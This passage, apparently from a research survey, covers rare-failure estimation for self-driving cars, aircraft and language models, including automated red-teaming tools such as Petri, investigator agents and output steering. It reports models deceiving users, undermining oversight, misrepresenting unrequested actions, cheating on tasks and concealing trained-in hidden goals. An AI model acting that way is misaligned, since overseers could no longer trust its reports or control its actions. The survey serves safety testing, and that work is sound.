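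All these results assume that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. In the simplest case, the probability of failure is the difficulty of the start multiplied by the weakness of the agent:

$$f_*(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ describes the agent. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, the predictor can learn the difficulties $g(x)$ from it with about 1,000 times fewer episodes. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

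Uesato and colleagues needed fewer episodes to estimate the failure rate than random testing did, and they took this as evidence that the predictor covered all the important failures. Neglected failures would get large weights and make the estimates erratic. As the fog example shows, a tester who runs only one campaign would probably never see those erratic values. Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates against reference rates from millions of random episodes. For testers without such rates, they suggest splitting the budget equally between random and guided tests, and using the random estimate if the random tests find several failures. This requires at most twice as many tests as random sampling alone.

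Later researchers extended importance sampling to disturbances that occur during a simulation. The driving study varied only the 12 numbers that described the track, and Delecki and colleagues write that such methods usually handle only a small set of inputs. Their method chooses a disturbance at every time step, depending on the current situation. They tested it on the pendulum, a car at a pedestrian crossing, an aircraft collision avoidance system and an F-16 fighter that must avoid hitting the ground. With 50,000 simulations per estimate, the method's typical error was between 6% and 18%, compared with 28% to 81% for random sampling. Unlike the DeepMind method, it requires a continuous score.

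### Crash rates for self-driving cars

A collision rate can be useful even when the software is not to blame. O'Kelly (2021), in *Accelerated Risk Assessment And Domain Adaptation For Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example of a robotaxi that is never legally at fault but gets rear-ended every day on the way to work. A search for at-fault crashes would find nothing wrong with it. If the simulated traffic includes drivers going the wrong way, a search for any crash will succeed with every car, so finding one is weak evidence that a car is bad. In both cases, the frequency of crashes distinguishes a good car from a bad one.

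*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) estimated such a frequency for a car on a simulated stretch of Interstate 80 in California. Neural networks trained to imitate drivers in recorded highway traffic controlled the five other vehicles. The disturbance model covered the vehicles' starting positions and speeds and 404 numbers that determined driving style. Each simulation's score was its shortest time to collision. In each round, the cross-entropy method kept the most dangerous 1% of the simulations and moved the proposal toward them. The resulting proposal boxed in the tested car and made the vehicles behind it 20% faster.

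The proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling. The gain in precision was smaller and depended on how many simulations it took to learn the proposal. For a driving program that relied on laser-scanner data, O'Kelly and colleagues used 500,000 simulations to learn the proposal and 100,000 to estimate the rate of the rarest events. The standard error was 8.9 per million, compared with about 4.6 per million if they had used all 600,000 simulations for random sampling.

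For a program that drove from camera images, learning took only 20,000 simulations. Another 50,000 gave a standard error of 18 per million, compared with 46 per million for 50,000 random simulations. In this case the method was more efficient than random sampling, even counting the simulations used for learning.

Sinha and colleagues later compared two neural networks that drive in a car-racing game. The networks' average scores were almost identical, 903 and 899, but the first scored very low in about 25 of every million races and the second in about 9.5. At the same budget, random sampling could not distinguish the two networks at these low scores. The new method reduced the squared error by factors of about 5 and 8.

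Importance sampling becomes harder on long drives because a scenario's weight is the product of the weights of all its steps. If a search makes each of 100 maneuvers 10% more likely than in reality, the scenario's weight falls to about 1/14,000. Other scenarios get very large weights, and a few of them can largely determine the estimate.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reduced this problem by interfering with the simulated traffic as little as possible. The surrounding vehicles normally behave as in recorded traffic. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous vehicle will make a hostile maneuver, such as cutting in. All the other vehicles keep their natural behavior, so they don't affect the weight.

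Training this network is difficult because dangerous events are rare in ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined the rest together. Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle testing center, describes the removed moments as long spans in which other drivers and pedestrians behave as expected. On a two-lane highway, this method removed 99.8% of all time steps.

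| Setting | Random tests needed | Tests needed with the network | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 meters per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometers per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |

Each row gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, not counting the training of the network. For the 400-meter highway, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million ordinary simulations, and the crash rate matched the one estimated with the network. The car crashed about once in 6 million ordinary tests and once in 310 tests with the network. As in other cases, the method helped more with finding failures than with measuring their rate: crashes became about 20,000 times as frequent, while the number of tests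 needed to estimate the crash rate fell by a factor of 2,100.

On the test track, a real car running open-source driving software responded to virtual traffic. No one could run 25 million ordinary tests to check that result, so the largest reduction in testing in the table is also the least certain. The estimates cover road layouts and other vehicles' maneuvers, but not weather.

Feng and colleagues also found that when the network learned from tests it had generated itself, the resulting estimates of the crash rate were too low. The training had seemed to be working, because crashes became more frequent as it went on. The researchers solved the problem by collecting the training data with a fixed strategy.

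### Certifying a set of safe starting conditions

Engineers often use a simplified model to calculate a set of starting conditions from which a system should be safe. More realistic simulations may reveal failures inside that set. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes a three-stage procedure for such cases in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. Engineers first find the region where failures are likely, then test that region more heavily, and finally certify an upper bound on the failure probability.

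The underlying method comes from Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. A surrogate model predicts where failures lie and selects new tests near the failure boundary. The tester then draws a shape around the predicted failures and samples from a defensive mixture of that shape and the disturbance model. With confidence $1-\beta$, the failure probability is no higher than

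$$\bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2 \hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7 \ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha},$$

where $\bar Z$ is the importance-sampling estimate and $\hat V$ is the variance of the weighted results. The last term allows for failures that never appeared in the tests. It is large when there are few tests. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 95% confidence, $N$ tests without a failure give a bound of about $17/N$, much weaker than the $3/N$ of random sampling. The method has an advantage only when the search finds failures and their weighted results vary little.

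Dietrich and colleagues first tested a car braking behind another. They calculated the safe set for braking at 8 meters per second squared, then simulated a car that braked at only 3. About 0.85% of the set led to a collision, mostly near its edge. As the number of tests grew, the new bound approached the true rate much faster than the standard one.

The second example was a drone that had to stay within a range of heights. After a million tests, the new bound was 1.38% and the standard bound was 1.43%, while the true rate was about 1.37%. The new bound was much closer to the true rate, but the difference would rarely change an engineer's decision. The surrogate model missed some of the failures, but the new bound still covered them because 85% of the tests came from the ordinary distribution.

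Both examples have failure rates near 1%, so random sampling would find a first failure in about a hundred tests. Neither shows how the method performs when failures are much rarer.

Another approach estimates the failure probability directly from the surrogate model. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, the study of runway detection, uses the surrogate to predict the outcome at 250,000 combinations of approach angle and distance, then takes the weighted share of predicted failures as the estimate. This requires very few real tests, but any error in the surrogate carries over into the estimate, and the weighting does not correct it. In 2023, the method's developers were using it to supplement the US certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

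DNV stresses that a certified bound depends on a realistic simulator and a suitable distribution of operating conditions. In the braking example, Dietrich and colleagues treated every combination of distance and speed in the safe set as equally likely, so the 0.85% is the share of that set that leads to a collision when the car in front brakes. To turn it into a crash rate, an engineer would need to know how often real drivers are in each situation and how often the car in front brakes that hard.

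## How do red teams search language models for failures?

A search in a flight simulator can follow a physical measurement, such as the distance between two aircraft. Text has no such distance. Red teams therefore have a judge, usually another language model, rate how badly each answer misbehaves, and they use the rating as the score. Other parts of the test have counterparts too:

| Part of the test | Aircraft or car in a simulator | Language model |
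|---|---|---|
| System under test | Autopilot or driving software | The model, with any tools it can use |
| What the tester varies | Disturbances, such as gusts or other drivers' maneuvers | The prompt, or a whole simulated situation |
| Score | Miss distance or robustness | The judge's rating |
| What keeps tests realistic | Disturbance model | Naturalness of the input |

The last row is the loosest match. A disturbance model gives the probability of each condition, while red teams usually check only that a prompt reads like something a person might write, which doesn't show how likely anyone is to send it.

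### Human testers and early automation

Human testers do a kind of guided search when they read each answer and decide what to try next. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic collected nearly 39,000 attempts by crowdworkers to make chatbots say something harmful.

Human testers are still useful when nobody knows in advance what a failure will look like. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers probed language models that could use email, a chat service, files and a command line. In some of the eleven cases it documents, models obeyed people other than their owners or disclosed sensitive information.

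In most automated methods, one model still writes test prompts for another, and a classifier scores the results. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) credits this pattern to Perez and colleagues (2022). *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan and colleagues, 2024) added a way to keep the prompts varied by sorting them into a grid by type of harm and style of attack. A new prompt competes only with the one already in its cell.

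Automated search can find more failures than people do with the same number of tests. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an adaptive search found 47 confirmed failures in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. With the same evaluation budget, human experts found 12, fixed templates found 18 and an earlier automated method found 23.

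### Evolving the ingredients of a prompt

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) applies evolutionary search to descriptions of prompts, because the search can't average two sentences the way it can average the starting positions of two aircraft. For a car's navigation assistant, the description might specify a bar, Italian food, a rating of 4 and a polite tone. A language model turns this into a request, such as "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4". The search then combines and changes the descriptions much as it would aircraft encounters. With 13 features, there are about 11.7 million possible descriptions.

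To test whether models give unsafe answers, Sorokin and colleagues ask the judge for a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail. For the navigation assistant, they can calculate part of the score by comparing the request with the restaurant that the assistant returns. A restaurant with a slightly low rating scores better if it serves the right food than if it doesn't. This calculation is the closest equivalent to a miss distance, but it works only because the assistant returns structured data and the tester knows what the right answer looks like.

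### Models that learn to write test prompts

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, start from an unwanted answer and look for prompts that would produce it. They train a second model, the investigator, to write these prompts:

1. Give the system under test many ordinary prompts and record its answers.
2. Train the investigator on the same data in reverse, so that it learns to guess the prompt from the answer.
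3. Have it write several prompts for each unwanted answer, and train it to prefer those that make the answer more likely.
4. Repeat the third step with a penalty for the kinds of prompts that earlier versions wrote.

Leaving out the terms that encourage variety, the investigator tries to maximize

$$\log p_m(y \mid x) + \beta \log p_m(x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the unwanted answer, and $p_m$ is the probability that the system under test gives to a text. The first term is the score. It can guide the search even when the answer is too rare to sample. If a new prompt raises the answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, a thousand sampled outputs would almost certainly show no difference, but the score rises by about 7.

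The second term rewards natural-sounding prompts, much as adaptive stress testing rewards likely disturbances. With suitable weights, the ideal investigator would write each prompt as often as it occurs among natural texts that lead to the answer. This resembles the ideal proposal in importance sampling, except that "natural" here means likely according to a language model, which differs from how often users write the prompt.

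The investigators succeeded on part of a standard set of harmful requests 100% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and 98% of the time against a larger Llama model. In a separate test, they got the system under test to state falsehoods 85% of the time.

For many kinds of misbehavior, the tester can't write down the exact answer in advance and has to rely on a judge. If the behavior is very rare, the judge rates almost every sampled output as harmless, and the investigator learns nothing. Transluce, a nonprofit lab where several of the same researchers work, has developed a smoother score. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on the lab's work, describes how answers from a separate proposal model are used to calculate a lower bound on the tested model's tendency to misbehave. If the proposal model can write some misbehaving answers, the tester can check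 how likely the tested model was to give them. Transluce has used this bound to train investigators on open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, according to its entry on 3Blue1Brown's jobs page, *3b1b Talent*.

### Simulated conversations and workplaces

Some failures appear only after a long exchange, or when the model has tools it can misuse. In October 2025, Anthropic released *Petri*, an open-source tool for finding such failures. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model then plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls, so it can simulate, for example, a company's email system. A judge model then scores the transcript.

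The auditor adapts to each reply. It can also roll a conversation back and continue differently, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, much as the search for racing crashes resumed from saved states. The announcement of *Petri* reports that a first run with 14 models and 111 seeds found models that deceived users, undermined oversight and cooperated with misuse.

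Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 seeds. Two auditors each ran every seed, producing 362 conversations per tested model, and three judges from different companies scored each conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 stood out for taking unrequested actions and then misrepresenting them when questioned. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many seeds could provoke each behavior, a number Anthropic calls largely arbitrary.

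People still choose where Petri searches, because they write the seeds. Anthropic's researchers collect a wide range of ideas, including situations that only future models might face. They then try draft seeds on a few models, sometimes including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. Using older models helps only if the stronger system fails in related ways, as with the weaker agents that Uesato and colleagues used.

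Much of the recent work aims to make the simulated situations more realistic, partly because models may recognize a test. In Petri 2.0, a classifier checks the auditor's messages, and the auditor rewrites any that seem implausible. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. This raised the transcripts' success rate in a realism test from 4.6% to 32.8% but did not significantly change how often the tested models cheated on their tasks. An add-on called Dish, described in *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, runs the tested model inside real coding software, so the auditor controls only the user's messages and the results of tool calls.

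Petri 3.0 includes Dish and connects to Bloom, a tool that studies one chosen behavior in depth. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders will see the results as neutral. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research. According to *Petri*, an unofficial summary of the system card (Anthropic's published report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 acted as auditors, and the final figures averaged the ratings of judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

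### Guided search against random prompts

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest comparison of guided and random prompts. The team, from BMW and two German research institutions, tested 18 combinations of a model and an application. Each method had two hours per run, enough for about 900 tests, and the results are averages over six runs. The random method used the same features and prompt-writing model as the guided search but chose the features without using earlier results.

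Five of the combinations show the range of outcomes:

| System under test | Failures, random | Failures, evolutionary search | Failure types covered, random | Failure types covered, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, safety | 21 | 155 | 54% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, safety | 77 | 216 | 76% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B, safety | 198 | 412 | 70% | 63% |
| GPT-5, open-source navigation | 56 | 209 | 88% | 81% |
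| GPT-5, BMW navigation | 123 | 191 | 95% | 94% |

In 15 of the 18 combinations, guided search found 1.5 to 7.5 times as many failures as random prompts did. In the other three, which used a BMW prototype that controls windows, lights and heating, guided search had a statistically significant advantage with only one of the three models.

Random prompts covered more types of failure in all five rows. But the coverage figures are based on equal numbers of failures from each method, so they measure how varied the failures were rather than how many types each method found in two hours. A search that finds seven times as many failures may still find more types in total.

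A contest for testing tools gave a similar result. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) describes four tools that tested an assistant that answers questions about a car's manual. A failure was an answer that left out a relevant safety warning. Each tool had two hours, and its score was the average of three measures: the share of tests that failed, the share of warnings that the assistant left out at least once, and the variety of the failures. The tools scored 0.59, 0.57, 0.55 and 0.44, while a random baseline scored 0.51.

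The tool with the highest failure rate made the assistant fail in 57% of its tests, about twice the baseline's 28%. But the baseline produced the most varied failures, covering 85% of the known types on average, slightly more than the best tool's 83%.

In both studies, a model rather than real users wrote the random prompts. It wrote malicious requests from randomly chosen features for the safety tests, and questions about randomly chosen warnings for the contest. Such prompts cause failures much more often than ordinary use does, so guided search has less room to improve on them, as in some of the Apollo tests. GPT-4o gave an unsafe answer in roughly 9% of tests with random prompts, so guided search could raise that rate by a factor of about 12 at most.

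### When repeated sampling does well

A tester can also keep the prompt fixed and sample more outputs. Skapars and Manino compared this with several search methods, measuring how strongly each could lead Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to encourage self-harm. Bloom generated 100 scenarios, each with three exchanges between a simulated user and the model, and a judge rated each conversation. Every method below except the single attempt had the same computing time.

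| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| One attempt per scenario | 23.5% |
| Best of eight attempts | 51.0% |
| Search for words to add to the user's message (BEAST-in) | 31.7% |
| A similar search that also inserts and deletes words (FLRT) | 33.5% |
| Revising the user's strategy after each attempt (G-PAIR) | 66.2% |
| Steering the model's own output (LogitTilt) | 99.5% |

Repeated sampling beat both word searches. The searches used their computing time on the wording of a single conversation, while repeated sampling had eight chances to get a bad output by chance. Repeated sampling lost to the method that learned from earlier attempts, which also had several tries.

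The most successful method in the table steers the random draws that produce the model's answer. At each word, it combines the model's ordinary probabilities with those the model would have if instructed to show the behavior. It also rules out words that would be too unlikely without that instruction. Adaptive stress testing similarly chooses the random seeds for a simulator. On average, the steered answers were at least as probable per word as ordinary ones, but a developer can't infer from this how often they would occur without steering.

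Skapars and Manino combined steering with strategy revision and tested it on four small models and eight behaviors. The combination beat ordinary Bloom in 30 of 32 cases. Repeated sampling eventually reached the same ratings but needed many more attempts.

Some published comparisons give one method far more attempts than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one. The new method counted as successful if any of its 392 attempts produced a harmful answer, while the older one had a single attempt at the end of its search. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

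They then tested plain repetition themselves. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods, without disguising them, and sampled 50 answers to each at a high *temperature*, which makes unlikely words more common. The judge flagged at least one answer as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% with about 50 attempts, and most had scored below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the small gap between 83% and 88% means little, but many of the more elaborate methods may have added nothing to repetition.

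Red teams can also score an attack by repeating it. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, run each attack many times and record how often it succeeds. The success rate can rank prompts even if the judge answers only yes or no. A prompt that succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts is a better starting point for further search than one that succeeds in 1 of 20.

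### Errors by the judge

A judge can miss a real failure or flag a harmless answer. Suppose it catches a share $t$ of real failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless answers. If the true failure rate is $\alpha$, the judge will on average report a rate of

$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each fail half the time and a judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, the judge catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of harmless answers, giving a measured failure rate of 46%. For the second, it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of harmless answers, giving a rate of 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers. Something similar happened in practice when two judges often mislabeled one of Claude 2.1's safe responses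 as harmful but rarely made such mistakes with other models.

False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If a model fails once in 1,000 answers and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, there will be about ten false alarms for every real failure. Repeated sampling makes this worse, because a judge with that error rate has about a 40% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless answers. The 83% result above may therefore include some false alarms. Some of the 160 requests were also harmless themselves. Of the ten requests about political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

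A guided search can multiply false alarms by treating one as a success and producing more tests like it, as the Dawn search did with faulty test scripts. Chouldechova and colleagues point to evidence that common judges wrongly count some nonsensical answers as successes. An attack that adds strings of meaningless characters to a prompt may produce more of these answers and so appear more successful than it is.

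Sorokin and colleagues measured their judge's accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if the judge catches most real failures and raises few false alarms. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.79 for safety, 0.71 for navigation and 0.96 for car control, where 1 is perfect. If the judge misses failures as often as it raises false alarms, a score of 0.79 means about one in five of the failures it reports is false.

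Better models may not solve this if the criteria are unclear. When ten BMW employees rated 30 answers from the navigation tests, they agreed fairly well on whether an answer was relevant but much less on whether it was too wordy.

One remedy is to use several judges, as Petri does, although judges with similar training may share mistakes. Skapars and Manino found that their local judge agreed closely with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which shows that the two judges are consistent but not that they are accurate. They also told the judge to give a lower rating if the simulated user directly asked for the bad behavior, which removes one easy way for a search to score well. According to *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's tool Docent turns a loose description of behavior into detailed criteria that human experts can check. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors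 separately for each tested model and attack method, then correcting the reported rates where the errors differ.

### Searches that repeat themselves

Like searches in simulators, searches of language models tend to repeat themselves, even with an accurate judge. Li and colleagues saw this when they trained investigators to make a model produce a given piece of text. To get the words "over the lazy dog", an investigator can tell the model to repeat them, or it can give the model "The quick brown fox jumps" to complete. Some investigators learned to rely mainly on telling the model to repeat the text because this worked so reliably.

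The penalty in the fourth training step discourages this. It changes the score to

$$\log p_m(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p_{\text{old}}(x \mid y),$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that earlier investigators would have written the prompt, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Once the earlier versions favor repetition, a prompt that uses it loses much of its reward. Later versions found other strategies, such as opening with a list of topics that leads naturally to the target text.

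Sorokin and colleagues added an archive to their evolutionary search. The search rewards prompts whose meaning is far from those already in the archive, and it regularly replaces tests that found no failure with new ones from unexplored areas. This raised the average coverage of failure types across all the systems tested from 72% to 78%, which random prompts also reached. It also reduced the number of failures found. In the safety tests of GPT-4o, the total fell from 216 to 114, compared with 77 for random prompts.

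Agents that investigate a model over many steps can get stuck on an idea too. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a test in which an agent must uncover a hidden goal that researchers trained into a model. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

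## Can the rate of a language model's rare failures be estimated?

A red team that makes a model fail in half of its tests still doesn't know how often the model will fail in ordinary use. That rate depends on the prompts that people send and on the random sampling of the model's outputs. If $p(x)$ is the probability that one output sampled for prompt $x$ is a failure, the overall rate is the average of $p(x)$ over those prompts. A rate of one in a million could mean that one prompt in a million always causes a failure, or that every prompt causes a failure once in a million attempts.

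Researchers often study these sources of chance separately. Some make the model deterministic and ask how often a random input causes a failure. Others fix the prompt and ask how often the model's random sampling causes one.

### Random inputs to a deterministic model

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, made the model deterministic. They work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety. A language model reads a string of *tokens*, which are words or word fragments, and gives every possible next token a score called a *logit*. In this study, the model always outputs the token with the highest logit. A failure is the output of one chosen target token $t$, and the task is to estimate

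$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[M(x) = t],$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's output for input $x$ and $\mathcal{D}$ is a known distribution of inputs. The target tokens are not harmful in themselves. They stand in for misbehavior, and researchers can check their true rates.

Wu and Hilton used models with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, such as random English words or random pieces of Python code. To find the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They then chose target tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to produce most targets even once.

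Two of their methods search for inputs that produce the target token and use importance sampling to correct for the search. One calculates how much each token at each position raises the target's logit, then draws the helpful tokens more often. It treats every position separately, so it can miss effects that depend on a combination of tokens. The other takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time and favoring changes that raise the target's logit.

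The other two methods use the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally on the way to an output. The simpler one records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and calculates how often the gap would close. The more elaborate one splits each activation into two parts and combines parts from different inputs. Suppose the target token appears only when two internal conditions hold, and each holds for one input in 10,000. If the conditions are independent, both hold for one input in 100 million, so a sample of 65,000 inputs will contain each condition about six or seven times but probably never both together. Recombining the parts of 65,000 activations gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to reveal such a rate.

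| Method | Typical error on the four-layer model |
|---|---|
| The same guess for every target | Factor of 14 |
| Bell curve fitted to the logit gap | Factor of 12 |
| Recombined activations | Factor of 9 |
| Input search, one position at a time | Factor of 7 |
| Input search by random walk | Factor of 5 |

The table converts Wu and Hilton's average squared errors, measured on a logarithmic scale, into factors. Input search did best, but its estimate is exactly zero if the search never finds an input that produces the target, because an importance-sampling estimate is a weighted sum over the failures in the sample. This happened often with the rarest targets, for which a usable estimate matters most. An estimate of zero can't distinguish a rate of one in a billion from one in $10^{20}$. Before calculating the errors, Wu and Hilton replaced the zeros with small positive numbers by fitting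 a correction to the known true rates. A developer who doesn't know the true rates couldn't make this correction.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

Another approach is to forecast when failures too rare to show up in testing will appear as more people use the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each prompt's *elicitation probability*, which is $p(x)$ for a chosen kind of misbehavior. Researchers can sometimes calculate this probability directly from the model's token probabilities, even for a prompt that has never caused a failure.

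Most of the risk usually comes from the few most dangerous prompts, and a larger set of prompts will contain worse ones. To predict how much worse, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

If $\psi_n$ is the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, they assume that

$$\ln \frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

once $n$ is large. They fit the constants $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend the line to larger $n$. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns, and one of the three, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line here.

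Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The quantity $-\ln p$ is a third lower for the second prompt than for the first. If the straight-line trend continues, each further tenfold increase in prompts lowers it by a third of its current value. The forecast probability is then about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 prompts, one in 60 for the worst of 100,000, and one in 15 for the worst of a million.

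Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models and the base models from which Anthropic had trained them. The prompts requested information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. Usually, a failure meant that the tested model produced one specific sentence containing the harmful information. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts was to elicit a failure.

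The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when forecasts for the worst of 90,000 prompts were based on 900 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the ten highest.

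Counting only one specific sentence as a failure is narrow, since a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. The method also correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

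The forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in real use. Attackers break this assumption when they adjust their prompts to the model's answers, and ordinary users break it when they find new uses for the model. The forecasts also assume that the ten highest scores are typical of the extremes. If one prompt in 50,000 belongs to an unusually dangerous kind, a test with 1,000 prompts will almost certainly contain none of them, and the line will not account for them. Estimates from a simulator that never includes fog are unreliable for the same reason. The largest deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while popular models answer billions of prompts a day.

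### Multilevel splitting inside the network

Researchers proposed several new estimators in 2026, some adapted from simulation practice. In July, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied multilevel splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem. Splitting needs scenarios that the tester can change slightly, which is difficult with text because replacing one token can change the meaning completely. Parulekar and Liu instead applied splitting to the model's activations, because these are continuous.

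The score is the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, and it corresponds to the miss distance between two aircraft. The method raises the required score step by step until the target token has the highest logit. To keep the activations realistic, it accepts or rejects each random change according to a probability distribution fitted to the activations of ordinary inputs. In tuning experiments, the loss was typically five times higher when this distribution was a bell curve than when it allowed more extreme values.

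On the same small models, splitting largely avoided the estimates of zero that input search produced. It was also less biased than recombining activations, which overestimated the rarest rates, but its errors varied more from one target to another. Splitting generally did better when overestimates and underestimates were weighted about equally, while recombination did better when underestimates were weighted much more heavily.

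Parulekar and Liu point out that some activations the method reaches may not correspond to any possible text. The "true" rates are also uncertain. A target with a rate of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives its reference rate a standard error of nearly 50%.

### Sampling from a deliberately less aligned model

The remaining 2026 methods hold the prompt constant and study the randomness in the model's outputs. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (September 2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues change the model's weights so that it fails more often. They then sample from the altered model and use importance sampling to estimate the original model's failure rate.

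To avoid overlooking some kinds of failure, the altered model has to make all of them more common by similar factors. Training therefore maximizes

$$S(y) - \lambda \sum_{\ell} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid y_{<\ell})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid y_{<\ell})\big)$$

on outputs $y$ from the altered model. $S$ is a score that rises as the failure becomes more likely. The sum measures how far the altered model's next-token probabilities $q$ have moved from the original's $p$ at each step. The training procedure raises $\lambda$ when the importance-sampling weights become too uneven.

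The score $S$ doesn't have to match the definition of failure exactly. If the failure is an AI agent gaining special permissions and then deleting important data, $S$ could reward just the delete command. Some of the resulting outputs would not be failures, but the estimate would count them as zero. A score that left out some kinds of failure would be a bigger problem, because training would not make the altered model more likely to produce them.

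Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most events were the appearance of one particular token in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. The table shows results for GPT-2 Small with outputs of 10 tokens, where 95% of the estimates had to be within a factor of ten of the true rate.

| Event | Rate | Random samples needed | Samples needed from the altered model | Saving in computation, including training |
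|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token (average of ten) | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
| "the", "was" and "connect", in that order | $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| "the", "was" and "connect", in any order | $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 800,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| "the", "was" and "and", in that order | $2.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | 1,156 | 96 | None (59 times more expensive) |

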